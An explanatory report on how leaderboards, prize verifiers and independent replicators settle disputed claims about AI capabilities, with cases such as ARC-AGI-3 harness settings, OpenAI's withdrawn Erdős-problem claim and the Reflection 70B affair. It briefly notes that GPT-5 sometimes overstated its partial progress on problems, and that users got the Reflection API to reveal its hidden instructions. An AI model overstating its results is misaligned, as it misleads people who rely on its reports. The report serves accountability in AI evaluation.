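# How leaderboards, prize bodies and independent replicators settle disputed claims about AI capabilities

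## Who checks claims about what AI can do

Companies that build AI models usually announce what those models can do as a score on some test, and outsiders often doubt these claims. Most of the people who settle such doubts hold no official position. They run public rankings of models, verify results for a prize, or rerun the models themselves.

Two honest scores for the same AI model can differ widely, as a disagreement in the summer of 2026 showed. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, publishes a test of small puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3, and its public ranking put OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model scored 13.3% on the games open to everyone with the foundation's test software, and 38.3% on those games once two settings let it keep its earlier reasoning and summarise long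 histories. In a reply included in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, accepted general-purpose settings of this kind as fair.

### The basic terms

OpenAI's 38.3% is a *capability claim*, a public statement that a named AI system can do a stated task at a stated level. Most such claims rest on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. In ARC-AGI-3, the tasks are games that come without instructions, and the scoring rule compares how many actions a model takes with how many a typical human player needed. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of research on AI testing, adds that a community of researchers typically chooses the tasks as its shared framework, and that the model with the best score then generally counts as the state of the art. A *leaderboard*,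 such as the one that listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%, is a public ranking of models, based either on a common test or on public votes.

A model takes a test through surrounding software, called the *harness*, which sets its prompts, its tools, what it can remember and how many attempts it gets. The foundation's harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. *Elicitation* is a tester's effort to get a model's best performance. OpenAI, for example, nearly tripled the score by finding better settings, without changing the model. *Contamination*, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can make a model look better than it is. If a developer trains a model on web pages that include an old exam and its answer key, the model may recite the answers, so a high score on that exam is weak evidence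 that it could solve a new one.

### Why most scores come from the developer

A developer has its model before anyone else, so its figures are usually the first and often the only ones. It also chooses where to publish them. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) describes how claims about models, which once appeared mainly in peer-reviewed papers, have largely moved to press releases and company blogs. The researchers collected the announcements for 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025, and found 231 different benchmarks in them. For 63.2% of those benchmarks, only a single developer cited results. Even the most popular, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Readers who try to compare two rival models using their developers' published results will often find no benchmark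 in common.

Developers increasingly write the tests as well. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that developers had wholly or partly created and then used on their own models, and more than half of these dated from 2025. A company can build a good test of its own product. The study covers only announcements, which are where most disputes start, and leaves out the longer technical documents that often accompany a release.

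No official body checks most of these scores. Governments have had little part even in writing the tests. They employed 0.4% of the benchmark authors in the 2025 collection, while industry employed 43.9% and universities 39.0%. About 72% of the tests in use had appeared within the previous three years, so a standards body that took a few years to approve a benchmark would probably finish after developers had stopped using it. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024), a position paper, gave a cultural explanation, arguing that AI researchers value work on data and tests less than work on new models and that the field has no counterpart to metrology, the science of measurement. The little criticism there is tends to come after a flawed test is already in use.

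Nobody is obliged to act on published criticism of a benchmark. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse published a review disputing many of the answers to chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used benchmark of expert-level questions. In the announcements that Baack and colleagues studied, more than 60% of the 2025 mentions of the exam came after the review.

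### The three kinds of adjudicator

In this report, an *adjudicator* is any outside person or body whose finding others treat as settling a disputed claim. Its authority lasts as long as people treat its findings that way. Adjudicators differ a good deal in how much of a test they control, and their degree of control limits what their findings can establish.

An *open leaderboard* ranks many models in public. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, uses what Reuters described as "anonymous, crowd-sourced evaluations". Members of the public compare models and vote, while Arena controls the website and how votes become a ranking. The ranking is good evidence of which answers people prefer, but much weaker evidence of which answers are correct. Artificial Analysis, which calls itself "the independent benchmarking company for AI", tests models itself, along with the cloud services and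 chips that run them. It therefore chooses the tests and settings, and it gives each model a score that readers can compare with those of other models.

*Prize verifiers* check a result against published rules before they award money or a certified score. The ARC Prize Foundation does both, and it controls nearly everything about a test. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* divides tasks into three sets. Anyone can use the public set. The semi-private set leaves the foundation only when it sends the questions to a model provider's servers during a test, and the foundation keeps the private set from nearly everyone. The foundation also picks the harness, decides which models to test, and counts a single run rather than an average of several. It publishes the score on its Verified Leaderboard, with a badge that the developer may display. It also runs a Community Leaderboard, where submissions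 get only a light review, so a score "on the ARC leaderboard" may not have been verified by the foundation.

Money limits how much even a well-organised verifier can do. According to its policy, the ARC Prize Foundation is too small to test every model people request, and it caps spending at $10,000 per run. The cap does not seem to hold in every case, since ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists costs between about $17,000 and $50,000 for one model at its various settings.

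The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven famous problems, but it runs no test and accepts no submissions. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to appear in a refereed publication, then survive at least two years of scrutiny and win general acceptance among mathematicians, before the institute may appoint a committee to examine it. The committee must have at least three members, at least two of them experts in the area. Clay then decides whether to award the prize. The ARC Prize Foundation posts replays of individual games, but Clay keeps its deliberations confidential for fifty years unless its boards approve their release, and a solver has no right to an explanation.

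A *replicator* is an outsider, with or without an institution's backing, who reruns a model or method to see whether the claimed result recurs. When OpenAI argued that GPT-5.6 Sol was better at games than its ARC-AGI-3 score suggested, it cited outsiders who had tested the model on commercial games. Piotr Migdał and Piotr Grabowski had shared its progress through the first stages of the puzzle game Baba Is You. The academic Ethan Mollick had shown it winning a daily challenge in the card game Slay the Spire 2, and Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, had streamed it playing Slay the Spire. None of them was rerunning ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI chose examples that helped its case, but they illustrate who does this work. A replicator controls the prompts, the settings and the number of attempts, while the model usually stays on the developer's servers. The result is a report, or sometimes just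 a video, of what happened in that test.

Some replicators get more access to a model by accepting the developer's conditions. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests how well models carry out long tasks, received two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, along with access to the model's unedited reasoning, which ordinary customers do not see. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR disclosed these terms at the top of its report. It also warned that its measurement depended heavily on its own choices, so another tester with the same access might not reproduce its figure.

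Volunteers began much of this work, but paid staff now do a large part of it. Arena and Artificial Analysis are companies. Arena started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and, when it was called LMArena, promised to remain a "neutral, open, community-driven space". Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that by June 2026 it was earning revenue from paid evaluations at a rate of $100 million a year. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) gives its October valuation as $3.1 billion. The ARC Prize Foundation, Clay, Epoch AI and METR are non-profits with staff. The unpaid checkers are mostly hobbyists, plus the mathematicians who referee and scrutinize proofs. Academics receive a university salary but are rarely paid for a particular check.

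### What a verdict can be, and what it is about

Suppose a developer announces that its model answers 80% of the questions on an exam. If outsiders rerun the exam and get 79%, the verdict is *upheld*. If they reach 80% only by giving the model ten tries at each question, which the developer never mentioned, the verdict is *narrowed*, meaning the claim holds more narrowly than the developer stated. If they get 50% with the developer's own settings and nobody can explain the gap, the verdict is *overturned*. If the developer has withdrawn the model, or the exam's owner refuses to release the questions, the dispute stays *unresolved*.

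Adjudicators have to judge how closely results must agree, and it helps when they write down the tolerance they use. The ARC Prize Foundation accepts a new score from an outside submission on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier version of its benchmark, if the results on public and semi-private tasks are within 3 percentage points of each other. On ARC-AGI-3 it allows a gap of up to 15 points, because the public games are harder than the hidden ones.

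A *reversal* is a public change to an earlier claim or verdict by the claimant or the adjudicator. The foundation's policy allows it to remove a verified result from the ranking and announce the removal. Clay may reconsider a refusal if new information emerges, but only after another two years. Adding a second score under a different label is not a reversal if the first score stands. After the dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol, the foundation began to report ARC-AGI-3 results under two named harnesses, one that is the same for every provider and one that uses the provider's own memory features. GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% under the first and 99.9% under the second, and both are correct.

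People who argue over a capability claim are often arguing about different things. Some dispute whether the result occurred at all, such as whether the model got the score or whether the proof is valid. Adjudicators are best at this kind of question, which a rerun or a line-by-line check can usually answer. OpenAI and the foundation hardly disagreed about whether the result occurred.

ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure how well a model learns in an unfamiliar setting, but OpenAI complained that the low score largely reflected a harness that discarded the model's reasoning. Researchers call the question of whether a score shows the intended ability construct validity, and rerunning the same test doesn't resolve it. Developers add to the problem by labelling the same test differently. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a coding test, but Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7% of the announcements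 citing it presented it as one. Others listed it under reasoning, and xAI at one point listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

People can accept a score and still disagree about its importance. By November 2026, the table in ARC Prize's *Results* showed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation had already written, when GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the games, that this was real progress but did not prove artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the world lacks.

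Mathematics separates correctness from significance more sharply. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems. Formal verification means that a computer has checked every step, using a language designed for the purpose, such as Lean, and this settles whether the theorem is true. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) welcomed the proof as a moment of "enormous historic significance", and said that the principles behind its prize concern not only correctness but also human understanding, which will take longer.

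Judging a claim starts with establishing exactly what the developer claimed, including the model, the test, the settings and the number of attempts. An outsider can then try to repeat the run. Both sides have to agree on the harness, and the rerun needs hidden questions if the developer may have trained on the original ones. Where a question has no single right answer, public votes can replace an answer key. Somebody also has to check the test for errors and leaks, but no benchmark is needed when people can verify an answer directly, as they can with a proof. The last step is to examine the checkers, including who pays them, how often they or the developers have had to retract something, and whether their findings are reliable enough for safety decisions.

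## Establishing exactly what was claimed

Nobody can check the statement "our model solves hard mathematics problems", because no result would prove it false. An adjudicator first has to restate it so that a test, a proof or an earlier paper could contradict it. In October 2025 OpenAI employees announced a result in mathematics and withdrew it within days, and the dispute was over what they meant by "found" and "unsolved".

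### A checklist for claims

Five questions cover most of what an adjudicator needs to know.

- Which system did the developer use, and which version? Several models can share a name, and the public may have no access to the one that earned the score. In 2025, for example, Meta entered an unreleased variant of its Maverick model on a public leaderboard.
- Which tasks did the model attempt, including the ones it failed? Ten solved problems mean one thing if it tried twelve and another if it tried 700.
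- What were the conditions, and how much did people help? The budget, the tools and the number of attempts all matter, and so does whether anyone supplied ideas or picked out the good answers.
- What is the comparison? "Superhuman" means little until the developer says which humans, with what tools and how much time.
- Does the developer say that the result is new? If so, who looked for an earlier one, and how hard?

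The mathematician Terence Tao made a similar complaint about AI mathematics in a 2026 lecture. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's summary in *FrontierMath Erdős*, he said that developers announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the cost, the amount of human guidance and how much of a solution had already been published. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems.

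### Ten "previously unsolved" problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in papers and letters. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom launched erdosproblems.com in 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. Each problem has a page showing its status, and visitors have been able to comment since August 2025. Anyone can post a solution or object to one, so the site now works as a public register of claims. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* reports that the site listed 1,221 problems on 17 October 2026, 576 of them resolved.

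*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) says that "open" on this site means, in practice, roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. In the site's list of common questions, Bloom tells visitors not to assume that an "unsolved" problem is actually unsolved. Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University, a co-author of the paper, spent time on Problem 490 as a graduate student before he discovered that someone had already solved it, in a paper with the uninformative title "On a problem of P. Erdős".

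One evening in October 2025, Sawhney was browsing the site and thought Problem 339 looked too approachable to be open, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* He gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the page, and on the first query the model found a paper containing the solution.

On 12 October, Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found an existing solution to a math problem. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) quotes him as calling the model "superhuman at literature search" and saying that it had "solved" the problem by realizing that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. Bubeck named the model and the problem and made it clear that the result was old, but he didn't compare the model's search with people's. He didn't say who had looked before or for how long, and one success doesn't show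 that a model searches better than people do.

Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then gave GPT-5 the rest of the site's open problems. Sellke reported solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and "significant partial progress" on eleven others. He worded this accurately but didn't say whether the solutions were new. Readers who had missed Bubeck's post and didn't know what Bloom meant by "open" couldn't tell that the solutions were already published.

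Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", and that all of them had been open for decades. Sellke had described only how a website labelled the problems, but Weil claimed that they had actually been unsolved, which was wrong. He also left out that two mathematicians had told the model to look for existing solutions, a detail that would have made clear which sense of "found" he meant.

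Bubeck had also used the phrase "found solutions", although The Decoder pointed out that he knew what GPT-5 had actually contributed. The AI critic Gary Marcus reported that 100,000 people viewed Bubeck's post and that Bubeck tried to backtrack the next day.

Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that GPT-5 had found references that solved the problems, and that he personally had not known about them. According to Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend only to be smacked down*, Weil admitted the error, said he had misunderstood Sellke's post, and deleted his own.

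The paper by Bubeck and colleagues, published that November, gave most of the missing details. For every problem marked open, Sawhney and Sellke gave GPT-5 a link or a screenshot and told it to search for a solution despite the label. They ran many queries in parallel with OpenAI's internal tools and used GPT-5 to filter the responses. The site still listed 685 open problems at the end of October, so ten solutions are about one for every 70 problems tried. The paper also lists partial progress on ten problems rather than eleven, and it separately lists a corrected misprint in the statement of another problem.

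A checkable version of the claim would therefore be that GPT-5 was told to search the literature on roughly 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open, and found published solutions to ten of them. Anyone can test that by reading ten papers. In the terms used for verdicts, Bloom's objection narrowed the claim.

### Two candidates for the first AI solution

The next dispute began early on Christmas morning in 2025, when Kevin Barreto, a volunteer and University of Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof for Erdős Problem 333. The problem asks whether every sufficiently sparse set of whole numbers lies within the pairwise sums of another, very thin set. Barreto and his friend Liam Price had been giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. Barreto wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, no AI model had previously solved by itself an Erdős problem that humans had not already solved.

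Barreto worded his claim much more carefully than Weil did. He named one problem, said that the model had worked autonomously, and stated outright that the result was new, which made the claim easy to refute. A few hours later a user called KoishiChan pointed to a 1977 paper by Erdős and Donald Newman, from which the answer follows. Barreto admitted the mistake and asked everyone on the site to search the literature harder. He wrote that this was the second time it had happened to him and that it was "quite gut-wrenching".

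Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that KoishiChan was replying for their team, led by Google DeepMind. KoishiChan could reply so fast because the team's AI agent, Aletheia, had located the 1977 paper earlier that month. The team was holding back its results until it had checked them all. Erdős had apparently forgotten his own theorem, since he published the question after the paper that answers it.

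On 4 January 2026 Barreto announced a proof for Problem 728, and this time the dispute was about what the problem asked. Erdős asked how far a + b can exceed n when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! exactly, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Taken literally, the question has trivial answers. If b equals n, the two products are identical, so the division always works and the excess is a, which can be as large as anyone likes. A sensible version has to rule out such cases, for example by keeping a and b below n by a fixed proportion.

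*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) records what happened over the next two days. The statement on the site was vague, and Barreto's proof settled one reading of it. Forum participants agreed on what Erdős had probably meant and judged the proof a partial result. Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the agreed version, and got a positive answer. By 6 January a second AI system, Aristotle, had turned the new argument into a formal proof. Some participants thought a person had contributed a mathematical observation, which would have made the solution human-assisted. Barreto explained that nobody had, and Tao vouched for him. KoishiChan then searched for an earlier solution and found none.

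A computer checked Aristotle's proof, so there was little need to argue about whether it was correct. But a computer check can't show which question Erdős intended or whether someone had already answered it. Volunteers had to settle both points in the comments.

Tao announced the result with unusual care. He wrote that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously" after some feedback on a first attempt, and in the spirit of the problem as the site's community had reconstructed it. To the best of his knowledge, the result was not in the literature, although people had found similar results with similar proofs. His qualifications covered the points in dispute, which were human help, the interpretation of the problem, and novelty. Novelty remains the least certain of these, because a failed search can't prove that no earlier solution exists.

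### How the public records classify solutions

Bloom's site mainly records whether a problem is open or solved, with the history in the remarks and comments. That is too coarse for judging AI, so Tao started a wiki that tracks what AI tools contributed to each solution. It keeps apparently new AI solutions separate from those for which someone later found an earlier one. The main categories are:

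| Category | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New | AI produced a solution, and nobody has found an earlier one | Problem 728 |
| Partial | AI settled one part of a problem with several parts | Problem 654 |
| Rediscovered | AI worked out a solution that people then found in print | Problem 1089 |
| Located | AI found a published solution | Problem 339 |
| Human-assisted | People supplied some of the ideas | Problem 848 |

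For Problem 848, Sawhney and Sellke combined an idea from GPT-5 with suggestions that three people had already posted on the site.

Entries on the wiki can move between sections, as the one for an AI proof of Problem 281 did. The proof was first listed as new, but KoishiChan then showed that the result followed from a 1936 paper by Harold Davenport and Erdős. The entry moved to the section for solutions with a precedent, even though the two proofs were quite different.

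A developer can accurately report very different numbers from one experiment, depending on which answers it counts. Feng and colleagues gave Aletheia the 700 problems that the site then listed as open, and its built-in checker passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians could grade 200 of those and found 137 fundamentally wrong and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Eight of the 13 turned out to have solutions in the literature, which left five that seemed new, three of them partial. The team had once counted nine new solutions, but the number fell as its members and outside experts read further, and by August Quanta Magazine put it at four.

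A second DeepMind team announced in May 2026 that its agent had resolved "9 of 353 open Erdős problems". Adamczewski and Bloom found that the 353 were formal statements, some covering only a part or a variant of a problem. The nine successes came from seven problems, four of which the agent had unambiguously resolved.

### Whether the distinctions matter

A mathematician who needs an answer gains as much from a forgotten paper as from a new proof, so someone could reasonably call all this pedantry. The October searches were also impressive. The question in Problem 339 came from a 100-page paper, and any of the about 700 papers that cite it might have held the solution. The paper that settles Problem 515 proves something more general and mentions neither Erdős nor his question. The solution to Problem 1043 is a brief side comment between two theorems, and it relies on an earlier paper in German,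 which GPT-5 translated. Sawhney and Sellke saw no case in which the model pretended to have found a correct reference, though it sometimes overstated partial progress. Bloom and Tao soon began to post failed AI searches on the site as modest evidence that a problem was open.

For a claim about what AI can do, it is essential to distinguish finding an existing proof from inventing one, and people may not notice which a model has done. Bubeck and colleagues include a warning from two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who asked GPT-5 about a problem in coding theory. After several faulty attempts, it gave them an elegant proof. They later learned that Noga Alon had published the same proof nearly three years before. When they asked a fresh copy of the model about the problem, it named Alon's paper.

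Sceptics would also have benefited from establishing exactly what was claimed. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier". Landymore, in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete "Embarrassing" Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*, concluded that ChatGPT seemed only to have copied "someone else's homework". That fairly described the ten solutions, but they were poor evidence about whether AI could produce original proofs, because Sawhney and Sellke had asked the model to search. The solution to Problem 728 came less than three months later.

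That solution was still a small one, and Barreto stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work. Bloom has criticised the use of his site to measure AI progress because many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. But he and Adamczewski describe the AI solutions to three famous problems, including the unit distance problem, as a "watershed". OpenAI had also changed how it made such claims. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes a report that the company published its unit distance result in May 2026 with remarks from outside mathematicians, including Bloom.

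Weil's post is still untrue, because people had published those ten solutions before GPT-5 existed. The later claims that hold up best cover the whole checklist. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom chose 68 conjectures with no known solution as of August 2026, and Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with no human guidance and a limit of $300 per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other models settled none. GPT-6 Astra also disproved Problem 1, which dates from 1931 and is probably the oldest still open at the time, but that attempt cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score and reported it separately, along with further attempts on larger budgets. Across all its attempts, which cost more than $220,000, the model settled five of the 68.

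## Running the model again

Once an outsider knows exactly what a developer claimed, the most direct check is to run the same test on the same model again. This requires getting access to the model, confirming that it is the same one, copying the prompt and harness, running enough questions, comparing the result with the known score of a reference model, and publishing the logs. A mistake at any of these steps can make an honest claim look false.

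### How to rerun a test

Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the billions of numbers it learned in training, and anyone with enough computing power can download and run them. Others keep the weights private and offer an *API*, a connection through which customers' software sends questions to the company's servers. Someone testing through an API gets whatever model the company is serving that day.

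Testers can easily identify downloaded weights by their *checksum*, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Two files with the same code are almost certainly identical. With an API, testers must rely on a dated name such as "o4-mini-2025-04-16", and the model behind the name can still behave differently from one week to the next. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes that company's explanation that three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded its Claude models' answers between August and early September 2025. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from the spring of 2026 to three changes in products such as its coding tool, Claude Code. The API was unaffected, so people who tested the same model through the API and through one of those products could have got different results.

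Even when a model's weights are published, a tester who rents a copy from a hosting company may get different scores. Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on many hosts, running the mathematics test AIME 2025 32 times per host and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, 16 times. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, called the differences surprising. According to Durner, in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, the copy on Amazon's Bedrock service scored 6.3 percentage points below the best host on GPQA Diamond and 10% below on AIME, although the scores later improved. A careful tester checks the host first, as Epoch AI did before running a DeepSeek model on a rented service. It confirmed on public benchmarks that the model did as well there as on DeepSeek's own service.

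The prompt and harness are harder to copy, because developers often don't publish theirs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* prints the full instructions for FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult and mostly secret mathematics problems. A model has to submit a short Python program that returns the answer. It can run code for up to 30 seconds at a time, and the conversation ends at a million tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Until November 2025 the limit was 100,000 tokens. Epoch raised it because models were increasingly reaching it. A model that thinks at length could therefore have scored higher in December than in October without any change to the model or the questions.

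The tester also has to decide how to count questions that the model never answers. When Epoch gave xAI's Grok 4 the 48 hardest private problems in July 2025, connection errors hit eight of them, and Epoch generally marked such problems wrong. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%. If it had also solved those eight, it would have scored 19%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) describes a worse case. At its highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's o3 returned answers for only 37 of 100 puzzles, and 82% of those were right. Counting the missing answers as wrong would lower the score to about 30%. The answers that came back first were also more often correct, so 82% was probably too high, and ARC Prize kept the run off its leaderboard.

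Running a second model with a known score guards against the tester's own mistakes. If an established model gets its usual score and the new one does badly, the harness is probably not broken, though it may still suit one model better than the other. Logs also let other people look for errors. In January 2026 Epoch found that its grading program had mishandled one problem, and because it had kept the models' solutions, it could grade them again without rerunning the models.

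### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, chief executive of the startup HyperWrite, released a model called Reflection 70B and described it as "the world's top open-source model". According to VentureBeat (2024), he had built it on Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights Meta had published. The additional training taught the model to check its reasoning before giving a final answer. The training data came from Glaive, Sahil Chaudhary's startup. Shumer had invested in Glaive but didn't mention the investment at the launch.

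Shumer's chart put the model ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o on several benchmarks. VentureBeat later explained that it had printed his figures because it didn't have the time or resources to run its own tests, and because most developers it covered had been forthright. The claimed score of 99.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, looked suspicious from the start. DailyAI's *Is Reflection 70B the most powerful open-source LLM or a scam?* points out that some of the official answers to GSM8K are wrong, so a model could score above 99% only by giving the same wrong answers.

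Two days after the launch, Artificial Analysis published its own result on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. Reflection 70B scored the same as Llama 3 70B, an older model, and well below Llama 3.1 70B, so the extra training seemed to have made the model worse.

Shumer replied the same day that something had gone wrong when he uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024) reports his explanation that the uploaded files mixed several models and that the company's internal version worked better. This was plausible, and he could have proved it by uploading the right files. He uploaded new ones, then said there was still an issue and that his team had started training again. That made the explanation less convincing, because a team with a good copy of a model doesn't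 need to retrain it to fix a bad upload.

Shumer also gave selected testers access to a private API. Artificial Analysis tried it and, as VentureBeat reported, saw "impressive performance but not to the level of the initial claims". Artificial Analysis said it couldn't verify which model it had tested and asked why Shumer hadn't published that model. The newer weights on Hugging Face did significantly worse than the private API.

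Users then investigated what was behind the API. Companies' models divide text into tokens differently, so the way a model handles tokens can reveal which family it belongs to. In *Report*, a Hugging Face discussion that gileneo opened, one participant gave three reasons for thinking that the API was passing questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The way it divided text suggested another company's model, users had got it to reveal its hidden instructions, and something seemed to be removing the word "Claude" from its answers. The participant thought that the API had later switched to GPT-4o.

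A user named nisten objected that none of this happened with the downloaded weights. In a second discussion with the same title, which gileneo (2024) also opened, others replied that they would expect this if the API served a different model.

Evidence from the downloadable files was much harder to dispute. Enigrand, another Hugging Face user, compared the last of the 15 files in two uploads with different names and found that the checksums matched. Someone else compared the weights with Meta's and concluded that Shumer had started from Llama 3, not Llama 3.1. A tester named Kristoph ran a copy hosted by the cloud company Hyperbolic on eight subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Reflection 70B scored within one or two percent of Llama 3.1 70B in seven of them and 3% better in mathematics.

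On 8 September an X user called Shin Megami Boson accused Shumer of "fraud in the AI research community". Two days later Shumer apologised and said he had got ahead of himself, but didn't explain the discrepancy. Chaudhary wrote that the scores he had given Shumer "haven't been reproducible so far". On Hugging Face, a staff member, clem, submitted an edit titled *update the model card to reflect the non-reproducibility of benchmarks*, which removed the chart and the words "world's top" from the model's page.

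Chaudhary published a post-mortem at the start of October, along with the weights, the training data and the code for training and testing. As VentureBeat reported, he had found a bug in the testing code. It mishandled responses from an outside API and so inflated the scores on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. His new figures were:

| Benchmark | Announced | Corrected | Change in points |
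|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9% | 90.94% | +1.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 55.3% | 55.6% | +0.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91% | 89.02% | −2.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 79.7% | 70.8% | −8.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.2% | 95.22% | −4.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13% | 87.63% | −2.5 |

Outsiders had shown that none of the weights they could download in September reached the announced scores, and that the private API served something better than those weights. Chaudhary admitted that the original MATH and GSM8K figures were wrong. Shumer conceded in October that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported". That is enough to overturn his launch claim.

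The claim that the API was secretly Claude remains unproven. Chaudhary agreed that some of the strange behaviour was real, including signs of a different tokeniser, but he denied using Claude or filtering any words. He also said that the API ran on Glaive's machines and that Shumer had no access to its code or servers. The users' evidence was fairly strong, but only Chaudhary could have shown what his servers were running in September. A sceptic on Reddit pointed out that Chaudhary had a month to train a new model to call itself Claude sometimes, which would make the earlier behaviour look innocent. Nobody produced evidence that he did this, but publishing the weights in October couldn't rule it out.

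The corrected scores also came from Chaudhary, and at least one outside run produced different ones. *Adding Evaluation Results* reports that the October weights scored 59.91 on IFEval and 0.00 on the hardest MATH problems on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. A score of exactly zero almost certainly means that the grading program failed to extract the model's answers. Reflection 70B writes out its reasoning and corrections before its final output, and Shumer's team had graded only the final output. If the leaderboard graded everything, the extra text could have lowered the IFEval score too, because IFEval checks whether a response follows instructions about its form.

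### Telling a real gap from luck

Chaudhary wrote that he had reproduced all but two of the original scores. Yuchen Jin, Hyperbolic's chief technology officer, had spent a weekend trying to make the model work. He replied that at least four scores had changed.

A test is a sample of the questions that its creators could have asked, so a score depends partly on luck. If a model would solve a fraction p of all such questions, and the test has n of them, the typical error in its score is the *standard error*:

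√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that solves half the questions, the standard error is about 9 percentage points on a 30-question test and about 3 points on a 290-question test. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. To find the standard error of the gap between two scores, a tester squares each score's standard error, adds the squares and takes the square root. Luck alone produces a gap of more than twice that standard error about one time in twenty.

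HumanEval has 164 problems, so Chaudhary's new score was lower by three problems, or 0.6 standard errors. On IFEval, which has 541 prompts, the drop was 1.3 standard errors. Either drop could be luck. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 problems, the new score was lower by 52 problems, or more than six standard errors, and MATH fell by even more points. Jin was right that four scores had fallen, but Chaudhary's "all but two" is fair if only drops too large to be luck are counted. The formula slightly overstates how much luck could explain, which favors Chaudhary, because both runs used the same questions and neither could have drawn an easier set.

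### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

When OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, the model scored just over 25% on FrontierMath. Fortune (2025) notes that earlier models had scored less than 2% on the benchmark, whose development OpenAI had funded. OpenAI released o3 the following April. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reports that Epoch published its own results on 18 April, in which the released model scored about 10%.

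If both runs had used 290 questions, the standard errors would be 2.5 points for OpenAI's score, 1.8 for Epoch's and 3.1 for the gap between them, so the 15-point gap would be nearly five standard errors. But OpenAI may have used an earlier set of only 180 problems. In that case, the standard error would be 3.2 points for its score and 3.7 for the gap, so the gap would be about four standard errors. A gap that large would occur by chance roughly once in 20,000 comparisons.

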